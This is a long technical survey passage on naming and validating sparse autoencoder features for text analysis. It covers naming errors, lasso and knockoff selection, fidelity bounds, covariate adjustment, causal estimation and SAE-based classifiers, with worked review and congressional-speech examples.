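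If a feature is inactive on texts that fit its name, the name may be too broad, or the feature may miss texts it should activate on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two explanations by testing features without using their names. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. For a feature that is active on mentions of watermelons, the new texts might be about a watermelon-eating contest or a recipe for sorbet. A feature's sensitivity is the share of its new texts that activate it.

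They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on internal activations of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth.

To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, human annotators compared some of them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. They judged 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated to the activating examples.

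The true share of features with gaps may be higher than 6%. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples and features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over some of a broader feature's texts.

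When the researchers added automatic names to the prompt, the generated texts became less likely to activate the feature. Based on samples, they attribute this to names that were too general or imprecise.

No one has run this test on text embeddings, though it takes only some invented reviews and an embedding model. There is reason to expect gaps, because TopK keeps only 32 features active per review, and a long review could mention a rude waiter along with so much else that feature 417 isn't one of them. Counting activations would then underestimate how common rude staff are. Annotations avoid this problem because the annotating model checks every review for the named concept.

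### Several meanings under one name

Suppose instead that feature 417 is active on 200 reviews about rude staff and 100 about long waits. The name "mentions rude staff" then has a recall of at most 0.67. "Complains about the service" might fit all 300 reviews but also 600 others, for a precision of 0.33. The accurate name is "mentions rude staff or long waits", but HypotheSAEs uses a naming prompt that calls for a single property, so it is unlikely to produce this name.

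Choosing the best of several candidate names doesn't solve this. One set of examples may lead to a name about rudeness and another to a name about waiting. The procedure keeps the name with the higher F1 and drops the other, even if the dropped meaning is the one that predicts ratings. McCann reports that Han and colleagues keep several names per feature, arguing that a single name hides such cases. Competing names can also be a warning sign, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent uses them that way.

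It isn't always clear whether a feature has two meanings or one broad one. Rude staff and long waits are both examples of bad service, so feature 417 may simply detect bad service. Testing it on other examples can settle the question. If the feature is also active when a waiter brings the wrong dish, "complains about the service" is a good name. If it is inactive on wrong dishes and lost reservations, it probably combines two separate concepts, which can happen when k is too low.

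### Naming a trait that only accompanies the trigger

When two properties usually occur together, it is hard to tell from examples which one a feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to complaints about unfair charges and is active on 300 of the 10,000 reviews. If 270 of those mention a dollar amount, a language model might name the feature "mentions dollar amounts". If 5% of the other reviews also mention one, the name gets an F1 of about 0.92 on a balanced test with random negatives. On all the reviews, the name's precision is only 0.36, because 485 reviews where the feature is inactive also mention an amount.

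A better test uses reviews that have only one of the two properties, because the two will also go together in more held-out reviews of the same kind. A happy customer might list what each dish cost, and an angry one might complain about a hidden fee without giving a figure. If the feature is active only on the complaint, the name is wrong. If the corpus has few reviews like these, a researcher can write some.

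One of Shen's examples shows that a name can pass a test and still misdescribe what a feature detects. The system explained its prediction for a rectal cancer trial by listing five concepts, each with the passage that activated it most strongly. The concept "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" counted as evidence that the trial would be completed, but its passage was "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

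It isn't clear what the feature detects. It was active in 74% of the test protocols, which seems high for cancer subtypes, though many trials mention some part of the body. Perhaps it responds to how protocols list their entry conditions, and the examples used for naming happened to involve cancer. The regression can still use the feature to make good predictions, but a clinician who read the explanation would get a wrong reason for this prediction.

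### Is the name at fault, or the feature?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* points out that a low fidelity score alone doesn't show what needs fixing, because high fidelity requires an interpretable feature, a good name and a reliable annotator. *DECODE* tries to separate bad features from bad names, using 16,384 features from the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models named each feature, and each name received three automatic scores. Three experts examined some of the features, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the rest.

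The experts put each feature into one of five categories. "Well-explained" features had accurate names. Names in the "missed syntax" category left out a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, and names in the "missed context" category left out a topic, field or tone. A better name could help in both cases. In the "noisy activation" category, the texts that activated the feature had no coherent pattern, and in the "incoherent splitting" category, two features divided a concept arbitrarily.

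| Category | Share of all features, across the three experts |
|---|---|
| Well-explained | 45% to 51% |
| Noisy activation | 43% to 46% |
| Missed syntax or missed context | 5% to 9% |
| Incoherent splitting | Less than 1% |

So most failures came from the features, not the naming. But these percentages are rough, because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand. The researchers checked the results against 233 features that one of them had labelled with a language model's help. The experts' own labels had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 over the five categories, but the classifier's labels had only 0.23 to 0.29.

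The main conclusion doesn't depend on the classifier, though. Among the features the experts labelled by hand, noisy ones were two to four times as common as those with a missed pattern. That sample was weighted towards difficult cases, and features with several meanings may have been counted as noisy, as the paper acknowledges.

On the same 233 features, the system's default score thresholds wrongly classified 58% of the noisy features as well-explained. The experts recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features but accepted fewer of the good ones than the thresholds did. Combining all three experts' labels gave better results than using any one expert's.

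If text embeddings behave similarly, better prompts and stronger naming models will help with only a small share of bad names. Dropping noisy features or training the SAE differently would be more useful. But dictionaries for a single corpus are much smaller than the one in this study, and no one has diagnosed their bad names in the same way.

### Random features with good scores

McCann cites two studies for a more basic criticism, that features can get good scores without any training. Heap and colleagues found similar automatic scores for SAEs trained on real language models and on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues found that random baselines matched trained SAEs. If these results hold, a good score can't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

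This matters less for a concept vocabulary than for research on how language models work. A model with random weights still produces different numbers for different words in real text, so an SAE could learn a feature for the word "refund", and "mentions refunds" would be an accurate name for it. Researchers couldn't use that feature to find out what the model has learned, but its name would describe the texts correctly, which is what a vocabulary needs.

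Random directions are a closer comparison for someone describing a corpus. Texts that lie far along any given direction in an embedding space are likely to resemble one another, so a language model can often find something they share. That may be why 20% of random directions passed Shen's standard test, compared with about 0.1% expected from guessing.

In Shen's study, the SAE's lead over random directions for trial completion grew from about two to one in the standard test to about six to one in a harder one. Another comparison used expert-written labels for 167 patient attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. The best single SAE feature reached an F1 above 0.5 for 58 of these attributes, compared with 19 for the best random direction. This test involves no automatic names, so a lenient judge can't explain the result.

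Random directions predicted whether trials would be completed almost as well as SAE features did. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on completed and terminated trials, was 62.9%, against 64.8% for the SAE, a difference that could be due to chance. But the SAE features were easier to name. Predictive accuracy alone is therefore little evidence that features' names are right, and a pass rate such as 46% is more informative when reported with the 20% for random directions.

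## Choosing the features that predict an outcome

Most features in a dictionary have little to do with any given outcome. A feature for sushi may be easy to name but of little use for predicting star ratings. HypotheSAEs therefore selects features before naming them, using only their activations and the outcomes. It names only the features it selects, so the selection method affects which concepts a researcher can find.

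### Selection with the lasso

Movva and colleagues use the lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, which is a charge on the absolute size of the weights. For a numerical outcome, it finds the weights β that minimise

```
(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁
```

Here y lists the outcomes of the N training texts, and Z is a table of activations with one row per text and one column per feature. The first term is the average squared error of the predictions Zβ. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a yes/no outcome such as party, a logistic regression with the same penalty replaces the linear one.

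The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and all have mean 0 and variance 1. Let c be a feature's covariance with the outcome. The feature's weight is zero if c lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, and otherwise it is c moved towards zero by λ/2. Suppose three features have covariances of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. With λ = 0.4, their weights are 0.30, 0.10 and 0. With λ = 0.8, only the first feature has a nonzero weight, 0.10.

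Movva and colleagues use binary search to find a λ that leaves exactly H features. If the middle value of the range leaves more than H, they continue with the upper half, and if it leaves fewer, with the lower half.

The researcher has to choose H, the number of features to select, and can miss findings by setting it too low. On congressional speeches, 20 selected features predicted the speaker's party less well than all 4,096 did, which suggests there were more than 20 distinct hypotheses to find. When Movva and colleagues raised H from 20 to 100, the number of significant hypotheses rose from 15 to 33.

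### Ranking by separation score

A simpler method is to compute a separation score for each feature and keep the H features with the highest scores. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) used a version of this as a baseline, comparing the texts that activate a feature most strongly with texts that don't activate it. This ranking treats rare and overlapping features differently than the lasso does.

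For a feature that is either on or off, the covariance with the outcome is p(1 − p) times the separation score, where p is the share of texts that activate it. Suppose a food-poisoning feature is active on 0.5% of reviews and has a separation score of −2.3, while a slow-service feature is active on 20% and has a score of −1.5. Ranking by separation score puts food poisoning first. But their covariances with the rating are −0.011 and −0.24, so the lasso will select slow service at a much higher λ. Scaling the features to equal variance would narrow the gap without reversing it. The lasso therefore favours concepts that explain many ratings. Ranking by separation score can surface rare concepts with large effects, but also flukes, such as a feature that is active on only three reviews, all with one star.

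The lasso fits all the weights together, so overlap between features affects which ones it selects. Suppose two features for rude staff have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and covariances of 0.50 and 0.47 with low ratings. A third feature, for parking, is uncorrelated with both and has a covariance of 0.25 with low ratings. All three have variance 1, and λ is 0.4. The first feature gets a weight of 0.30. This leaves the second with a covariance of 0.47 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.185, which is below the cutoff of λ/2 = 0.2, so its weight is zero. The parking feature gets a weight of 0.05. With H = 2, the lasso selects the first rude-staff feature and the parking feature, while ranking the features individually would select both rude-staff features.

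The choice between near-duplicates can change with the sample, since the second feature might have the higher covariance in another set of reviews. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, used the lasso to select SAE features that predicted a simulated yes/no variable, adding features until a statistical test no longer showed that the rest would help. Depending on the random seed, this took between 22 and 109 of the 128 features. They suspect that many features carried the same information. If the lasso leaves out a feature, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature doesn't predict the outcome.

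The lasso also leaves some repetition. Six of the 15 significant Yelp hypotheses are about poor service or staff behaviour, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". Their features presumably differed enough for each to improve the predictions a little, though their names are hard to tell apart.

### From a predictive feature to a predictive name

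Selecting features by their activations only makes sense if a feature's name will predict the outcome about as well as the feature does. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two can differ, which they call a triangle inequality. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

```
|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ δ,   where δ = (1 − m) / u
```

S is the absolute separation score, and δ is the fidelity measure from the previous section. Here m is the lower of precision and recall, and u is either the share of texts that don't fit the name or the share that don't activate the feature, whichever is smaller.

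The first of the proof's two steps compares the average outcome of texts that fit the name with that of texts that activate the feature. Texts that do both make up at least a share m of each group, so the rest make up at most 1 − m. Since outcomes can't differ by more than 1, the two averages differ by at most 1 − m.

Second, the average over texts that don't fit the name differs from the average over texts that don't activate the feature by at most (1 − m)(1 − u)/u. When the concept is rare, these groups are large, so the same mismatched texts change their averages less. A separation score subtracts this second kind of average from the first, so the two limits add up to δ = (1 − m)/u.

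For a rare concept, u is close to 1. If a feature has a separation score of 0.30 and m is 0.90, δ is about 0.10, and the name's score must lie between 0.20 and 0.40. If m is 0.79, the range is 0.09 to 0.51.

The value 0.79 is the median F1 of the best of ten names for each Yelp feature. Using it as m is generous because F1 is never lower than m and is usually higher. For example, a name with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.91 also has an F1 of 0.79, but its δ is 0.30, so its separation score could be zero. The median F1 also comes from a balanced sample of strong and weak activations, whereas the inequality requires precision and recall over all texts.

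For a rare concept, the inequality guarantees that the name predicts anything only if m is greater than 1 − S(feature). The table applies this condition to some of the published hypotheses, assuming that each feature has the same separation score as its name. Star ratings run from 1 to 5, so the Yelp score is divided by 4.

| Hypothesis | Separation score | m must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp: food poisoning | 0.58 | 0.42 |
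| Congress: criticises the handling of the Iraq war | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Headlines: photography or images | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Headlines: being surprised or shocked | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Headlines: a male protagonist | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Congress: freedom or liberty | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The photography hypothesis had the largest separation score of any significant headline hypothesis. With m = 0.79, the inequality guarantees it a score of only 0.05. It guarantees nothing for the other 14, none of which scored above 0.16. This comparison is rough because the headlines come in pairs and the inequality is about single texts. Common concepts need even better names, because if 40% of texts fit a name, u is at most 0.6 and δ rises from 0.21 to at least 0.35.

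The inequality describes the worst case, in which the mismatched texts have the most extreme outcomes possible. Names often do better than this in practice. For example, "mentions a waiter shouting" misses most of the reviews that activate the invented feature 417, but customers who were insulted rather than shouted at probably gave similar ratings. The inequality also treats a feature as on or off, while the lasso uses the exact activations. The inequality is therefore a reason to expect the method to work when names are good, but each hypothesis still has to be tested by annotating held-out texts.

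### Testing many features at once

If none of 4,096 features were related to party, and a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% level, about 205 would still appear significant. The lasso doesn't solve this problem, because the search for λ ends when H features are left. With H = 20, it would return 20 features even if the outcomes were random numbers.

Movva and colleagues deal with this by testing only the 20 named hypotheses, on texts that weren't used to choose them. Twenty tests at the 5% level would still produce one false positive on average if none of the hypotheses were true, and the chance of at least one would be 64% if the tests were independent. They therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests and gives a threshold of 0.0025. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%. They don't need to correct for all 4,096 features, because the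 lasso selected the 20 without using the held-out texts.

This only works if the held-out texts are independent of the others. Upworthy, the website the headlines come from, sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues kept any headline from appearing in both the training and the held-out data. They also kept all excerpts from one congressional speech in the same part of the data, and used only one excerpt per speech for the final test, so that excerpts from the same speech would not count as separate pieces of evidence.

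Their test puts all 20 annotations into one regression, so a hypothesis is significant only if it adds information to the other 19. This penalises repetition, but it can make the results hard to interpret. For congressional speeches, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant even though its separation score was only 0.01. Republicans gave almost the same share of speeches with and without the concept, so guessing a speaker's party from it alone would work little better than chance. Perhaps speeches about growth often discuss government spending too, a topic more common among Democrats, and this hid a Republican tendency to talk about growth.

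Bonferroni is strict for someone who wants to keep many features. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among everything selected. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another, and with the other features, as the originals do. They are generated without using the outcome, so they can't add any information about it.

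A lasso then predicts the outcome from the originals and the copies together. Each feature gets a score W, the absolute weight of the original minus that of its copy. If a feature has nothing to add, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have W at or above t. The method uses the smallest t for which

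```
(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q
```

where q is the target rate. If 30 features score at least 0.2 and two score −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 3/30, so t = 0.2 is acceptable for q = 0.1. The top of the fraction is never less than 1, so with q = 0.1 the method selects either at least ten features or none. That makes it unsuitable for a list of five hypotheses.

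Enkhbayar applied this to features of a small language model, Pythia-70M, and 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. He tested the 512 most active of the model's 32,768 features and kept 129 at q = 0.1. If the guarantee holds, on average at most 10% of the features selected this way would be false, or about 13 in a selection of 129.

The other 75% may still carry signal relevant to the task, although he concludes that they carry none. The method tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other features, so it can reject a near-duplicate of a useful one. It can also miss weak relationships.

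The guarantee also depends on good knockoff copies. Enkhbayar generated them as if activations followed a normal distribution, which fits poorly because activations are often zero. The problem could be worse for text embeddings, since most features are inactive on nearly all texts. Knockoffs also test only the features, so a researcher would still have to test the names.

### Predictors that reflect something else

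A concept can pass all these tests and still help little in answering the researcher's question. Xu and colleagues cite Taddy's (2013) finding that talk of national parks predicts a politician's party. Parks are not a partisan subject, but some states have much more public land than others.

Suppose there are 1,000 speeches by politicians from western states, 70% of them Republican, and 1,000 from eastern states, 40% of them Republican. National parks are mentioned in 200 of the western speeches and 20 of the eastern ones. Within each region, both parties mention them equally often. Overall, 67% of the speeches that mention parks are Republican, compared with 53% of the others. The separation score is 0.14, although it is zero within each region. New speeches from the same politicians would show the same pattern, so testing on held-out data can't reveal the problem.

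Some of the published congressional hypotheses may have a similar explanation. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" had a separation score of 0.30 in favour of Republicans. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party handles much of the scheduling, so the phrase may reflect who was in charge more than what the parties believed.

Xu and colleagues let the researcher name covariates, other properties of the texts that the selection should take into account, such as region or policy area. Each combination of covariate values forms a stratum, a group of comparable texts. They identify two ways selection can go wrong if it ignores strata.

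Stratum imbalance occurs when differences in large strata obscure those in the stratum the researcher cares about. Sign reversal occurs when a concept has opposite relationships with the outcome in different strata. For example, quick service might raise ratings by one star at lunch counters and lower them by one star at expensive restaurants, where customers feel rushed. If the two strata are the same size and mention quick service equally often, the average effect is zero, so selecting the feature doesn't improve an ordinary lasso's predictions.

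Their demeaned-reweighted-lasso addresses the first problem. It subtracts the stratum's average from each activation and each outcome, so only differences within strata remain. In the national parks example, this would remove the relationship with party completely. The method then gives texts from small strata more weight, so every stratum counts about equally. It assumes that a concept's relationship with the outcome has the same direction in every stratum.

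Their interaction-lasso drops that assumption. For each covariate, it adds a copy of every feature multiplied by that covariate, so a feature can have a different weight in each stratum. A feature ranks highly if its general weight or any of its stratum-specific weights is large. The drawback is that with 1,024 features and three covariates, the regression has 4,099 columns, and the added ones are zero for almost every text.

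### Tests with known differences

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills, divided into sets A and B so that the true differences were known. In the stratum-imbalance test, each run used three social-policy topics and three topics on government and the economy. Within each topic, A and B had different subtopics, such as mental health in A and the drug industry in B. The task was to find the three social-policy differences, and the covariates marked which summaries belonged to each social-policy topic. The share of social-policy summaries was r in A and 1 − r in B.

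For sign reversal, five subtopics belonged to A and five to B before 2011, and they swapped places afterwards. The covariate was the period.

GPT-4.1 compared each generated hypothesis with the true difference that matched it best and scored their meanings as the same (1), related (0.5) or different (0). The table shows this score, called surface similarity, averaged over ten runs. In the last two rows, a language model wrote hypotheses directly from 20 example texts, drawn either from the two sides of each true difference or at random.

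| Method | r = 0.50 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.20 | Sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.557 | 0.383 | 0.393 | 0.484 |
| Ranking by separation score | 0.487 | 0.397 | 0.333 | 0.460 |
| Demeaned-reweighted-lasso | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.448 |
| Interaction-lasso | 0.407 | 0.363 | 0.357 | 0.600 |
| Examples of the true differences | 0.750 | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.716 |
| Random examples | 0.280 | 0.400 | 0.347 | 0.418 |

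At r = 0.20, the ordinary lasso scored 0.393, not much more than random examples. The demeaned-reweighted-lasso scored 0.730, about as much as a language model given examples of the true differences, so better selection could hardly have raised this score. It had more room to improve on a stricter measure, which checks whether the hypotheses pick out the right bills. Its F1 on that measure was 0.534, compared with 0.230 for the ordinary lasso and 0.684 for the true examples.

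The test's design explains part of the lasso's low score. Each run had six real differences, but the methods could return only three hypotheses, and only those about social policy counted. A lasso that found three real differences on government and the economy would have scored close to zero. The covariates also came from the human labels that defined the task, whereas a researcher with a real corpus has to guess which covariates matter. The results show that the method works well with the right covariates, but not how often researchers will choose them.

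Neither method worked for both problems. Only the interaction-lasso clearly beat the ordinary lasso under sign reversal, but it did worse under imbalance. A researcher therefore needs some idea of whether reversals are likely. Xu and colleagues suggest looking at the differences within each stratum where possible.

### What experts thought of the hypotheses

Xu and colleagues compared the ordinary lasso with the demeaned-reweighted-lasso on two sets of real texts. The first was the congressional speeches, with a covariate for whether a speech discussed policy or only procedure. The second was about 10,000 excerpts from mathematics lessons, where the outcome was how well the teacher dealt with students' errors and the covariate was how well the teacher managed behaviour. Each method produced ten hypotheses per dataset, and two experts per dataset rated all of them for helpfulness from 1 to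 5. Xu and colleagues then compared the ratings of the hypotheses found by only one method.

The average rating was 3.10 for the demeaned-reweighted-lasso and 2.50 for the ordinary lasso. Each method had only five unique hypotheses, two for the speeches and three for the lessons, and two experts rated each hypothesis. Each average therefore comes from ten ratings. The totals differ by six points, so one expert with different tastes could have removed most of the difference.

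The content of the hypotheses is more informative. For the lessons, two of the three hypotheses that only the ordinary lasso found were about classroom management, such as handing out papers. The hypotheses that only the other method found included one about students explaining concepts to one another in small groups, which is more closely related to how teachers handle errors.

For the speeches, the change was smaller. Three of the eight hypotheses that both methods found were about Senate procedure, which the covariate was meant to account for. Subtracting stratum averages removes the difference between procedural and policy speeches, but the parties can still differ within the procedural ones, for example in who announces committee meetings. A researcher who wants no procedural hypotheses would do better to remove procedural speeches from the corpus.

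### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Xu and colleagues state that their methods don't establish that a hypothesis is causal, because they can't correct for covariates that the researcher left out. The headlines seem to be an exception, since Upworthy randomly chose which of several headlines for the same article each user saw. If one headline gets more clicks than another, and the difference isn't due to chance, the headline caused it.

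The experiments randomised whole headlines, not single properties. A headline that mentions being shocked may also promise a video, and the video may be what attracts readers. Putting both concepts into one regression helps if the vocabulary contains both, but it can't separate the effect of "shocked" from that of an unmeasured property. An editor who adds the word to every headline might therefore see no increase in clicks.

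A better test would use headlines that differ in only one property. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes generating such texts with an SAE trained on a language model's internal activations. Changing one feature while the model generates text produces versions that differ mainly in one concept. The versions may still differ in other ways, so the method also measures how strongly each text expresses the concept and uses text embeddings to adjust for the other differences. It first removes the concept from the embeddings, because otherwise the adjustment would remove part of the concept's effect.

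SAE features can also help when the text affects both the cause under study and the outcome. Zhong and colleagues give the example of whether reading news on a phone makes people share more articles. An article's subject may influence both which device people read it on and whether they share it, so a fair comparison has to be between people who read similar articles on phones and on computers.

Their method trains an SAE on the articles' embeddings and uses the lasso to select features that predict the supposed cause (the device) rather than the outcome. It then compares texts with similar values on those features. In *From Tokens to Policy* (2026), SAE features are instead candidates for the characteristics that make a treatment work better for some people than for others.

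To measure the error, Zhong and colleagues used real texts with simulated causes and outcomes, and set the true effect to 2. With newsgroup posts about computers, religion or other subjects, the estimate was off by 0.157 on average without adjustment. Matching on selected SAE features reduced this to 0.027, compared with 0.104 for an earlier method based on a topic model. With EU laws, which can have several subjects at once, both methods reduced the error from 0.286 to about 0.03. An estimator that uses the features in regressions instead of matching texts still had an error of 0.13 on the laws.

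Matching also discarded most of the data. It found partners for only 5% of the posts and 0.4% of the laws that had received the simulated treatment, while the topic model kept 21% of the laws. The simulated effect was the same for every text, so this loss did not distort the estimate. Real effects usually vary, so an estimate from 0.4% of the texts might not apply to the rest.

Feature names let a researcher check the adjustment. When religion was one of the subjects that affected both cause and outcome, a frequently selected feature had a name about Bible references. If no such feature had appeared, the researcher would have had reason to distrust the estimate. But this check only covers influences that the researcher can think of and that show up in the text. If phone readers are younger, and younger people share more articles whatever the subject, no feature of the articles can correct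 for age.

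## Scoring texts by feature activation or by concept name

Suppose feature 417 is named "mentions rude or aggressive staff". A researcher can score a new review by running the SAE and reading the feature's activation, or by asking a language model whether the review fits the name. The two scores agree only as far as the name accurately describes what the feature detects.

The difference between scoring by activation and scoring by concept name matters most when someone uses a score to explain a decision. A classifier might flag a review as negative, with "mentions rude or aggressive staff" as the stated reason. If the classifier runs on activations, it flagged the review because feature 417 was active, and the explanation is false whenever the name doesn't fit the review. If it runs on a model's annotations of whether the name fits, the explanation correctly describes how the classifier reached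 its decision, though the annotation itself may be wrong.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case among features of a language model's internal activations. One feature distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o had named it "names of researchers and scientific authors". A classifier that used this feature's activations would nearly always be right, but the name would give an absurd reason for its predictions. A classifier that used annotations of whether a place such as Florence is the name of a researcher would be almost useless, although its explanations would match how it made its predictions.

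Scoring texts by concept name sometimes works better than scoring them by feature activation. Another feature in the same study, named for mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't activate on the French phrase. A language model that reads French could apply the name to both sets of sentences.

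### What each score costs and records

Scoring texts by feature activation is far cheaper than annotating them by concept name. At GPT-5-mini's price, annotating a million new reviews for 20 concepts would cost $1,750. The gap is wider during the search for concepts. Movva and colleagues estimate that two methods that annotate every training text would each need more than $500 and 78 hours for 200,000 Yelp reviews. HypotheSAEs costs about $1 and takes about 20 minutes.

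Annotations have a practical advantage once the search is over, because anyone can apply the name to a different set of reviews, using another language model or by hand, without the SAE or its embedding model.

An activation also has a size, whereas these annotations are only yes or no, so a label for rude staff treats a curt waiter the same as a violent one. Suppose three reviews have activations of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 for rude staff, and ratings of 4, 3 and 1 stars. A straight line through the activations predicts all three ratings exactly. If an annotator says no to the first review and yes to the other two, the best prediction for both of those is 2 stars, and R-squared falls from 1 to 0.57.

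The size of a feature's activation isn't always a good measure of how much of the concept a text contains. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) describe a feature that activated most strongly on news articles about nuclear weapons and more weakly on articles about international conflict in general. Another feature activated most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle, but also weakly on the verb "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. Counting every nonzero activation as an instance of the concept would include such articles. A higher cutoff would exclude them, but also some articles that mention the right subject only briefly.

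### Where predictive information gets lost

Movva and colleagues measured how much each step of HypotheSAEs reduces predictive accuracy. They fitted a separate regression on each of four inputs: the text embeddings, the activations of all SAE features, the activations of the 20 selected features, and the annotations for those features' names.

The main loss came at a different step in each dataset. On headlines, AUC fell by 0.08 between the embeddings and the full set of SAE activations, a large drop given that the final hypotheses reached 0.69 and guessing gives 0.5. Better names can't recover this loss, because the information is missing from the features. On congressional speeches, the only loss came from keeping 20 of the 4,096 features, and replacing their activations with annotations caused no further loss. On Yelp, there was little loss until the naming step, where R-squared fell by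 0.06 to 0.76.

Movva and colleagues give three reasons for the Yelp loss: the names may be imperfect, GPT-4o-mini may have annotated the reviews badly, or yes/no answers may be too coarse. They don't separate the three, but a researcher could. Turning the activations into yes/no values and refitting the regression would show how much of the loss comes from coarseness. Having people or a stronger model annotate the same reviews for the same names would show how much comes from the annotator. The remaining loss would be due mostly to the names.

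They take the equal accuracy for Congress as a sign that the names there fit their features very closely, which is plausible but not proven. An annotator reads the whole excerpt and can find cases that the feature missed, which could make up for accuracy lost elsewhere. A name can also describe something slightly different from its feature and predict party just as well. Measuring the names' precision and recall against the activations would give better evidence.

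### When the annotator is wrong

Even a low rate of annotation errors can make a rare concept look much less predictive than it is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews mention food poisoning, and their ratings are 2.3 stars lower on average than the rest. The annotator correctly marks 95 of them but also marks 2% of the other reviews, which adds 198 false cases with ordinary ratings. Only 32% of the marked reviews mention food poisoning, so the separation score shrinks from −2.3 to −0.74.

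The published score for food poisoning on Yelp was −2.32, so GPT-4o-mini probably made few random errors of this sort. But errors that depend on the outcome can have the opposite effect. Suppose 1,000 reviews mention how long the food took, and their average rating is 3.8 stars, the same as for all other reviews. The annotator correctly marks these as containing the concept, but it also marks 500 angry reviews that never mention the time and average 1.5 stars. The marked reviews now average 3.03 stars and the others 3.94, which gives a separation score of −0.90 even though the concept is unrelated to ratings.

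Held-out data doesn't protect against this, since the annotator will misread angry reviews there too. A larger sample only makes the false result more statistically significant. In HypotheSAEs, the annotator model also helps choose between candidate names, so a consistent misreading can affect both the choice of a name and its final test. A person needs to read some of the annotated reviews, particularly those marked "yes" that don't seem to fit the name.

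### Text classifiers built on SAE features

HypotheSAEs ends with a regression on annotations, a classifier that uses concept names. Most text classifiers in this literature use feature activations instead. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) built one to imitate a language model's decisions. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool for inspecting an existing classifier. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to detect text written by AI.

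| System | What produces the decision | How users learn what a feature means |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Annotations | From its name |
| Le Bail and colleagues | Activations | From texts that activate it |
| SAEfarer | An existing classifier, explained through activations | From texts that activate it |
| Dugan and colleagues | Activations | From its name |

Le Bail and colleagues start with a language model that sorts texts into classes, such as news topics. They train an SAE on the model's internal activations, jointly with a small classifier that has to reproduce the model's decisions from a reserved group of features. In the main experiments, they extracted 20 concepts. They penalize features that activate on more than 10% of texts, because ordinary SAEs trained on these small datasets tended to learn features that were active on a large share of the texts.

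Tests of the method covered seven language models and four datasets. Replacing a model's internal activations with a reconstruction from the extracted concepts left the decision unchanged for 96% to 98% of texts, depending on the model. Removing one concept changed the decision for 10% to 18% of the texts that had activated it, compared with 2% to 16% for an ordinary SAE. Both interventions directly test whether the features affect the decision, which a correlation between features and decisions can't establish.

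Le Bail and colleagues' method doesn't name its features, so it can't mislabel them. To measure a feature's coherence, they embed the sentences that activate it and compute the average similarity between the embeddings. Their features scored higher than those of the four methods they compared it with. But this measure favours features about a subject. Sarcastic sentences can be about anything, so a good feature for sarcasm might score poorly. Users also can't tell from a high score what the sentences have in common.

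Kerrigan and colleagues leave that question to the user. Their example is a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. Their tool, SAEfarer, ranks features by how the model classifies the articles that activate them. For instance, a user can look for features that activate on science articles the model misclassifies as business news, then read examples and type in new text to see whether a feature activates. The rankings show correlations, so a feature that accompanies a mistake may not have caused it.

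Five PhD students tried the tool for half an hour each. They liked the rankings, but the snippets often had too little context to show what a feature meant, and some students couldn't reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own text. Without names, each user has to name the features and can make the same mistakes as a language model. This is also too slow when thousands of classifier decisions need to be explained.

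### A detector that filters features by name

A detector of AI-written text needs explanations that a person can check, because its output may affect whether a student passes or a peer reviewer faces an accusation. Dugan and colleagues use SAEs on four layers of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and take each feature's highest activation in each document. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite names each feature from ten documents, then uses the name to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. Each feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and true rankings, and only features that score above 0.7 enter the final regression.

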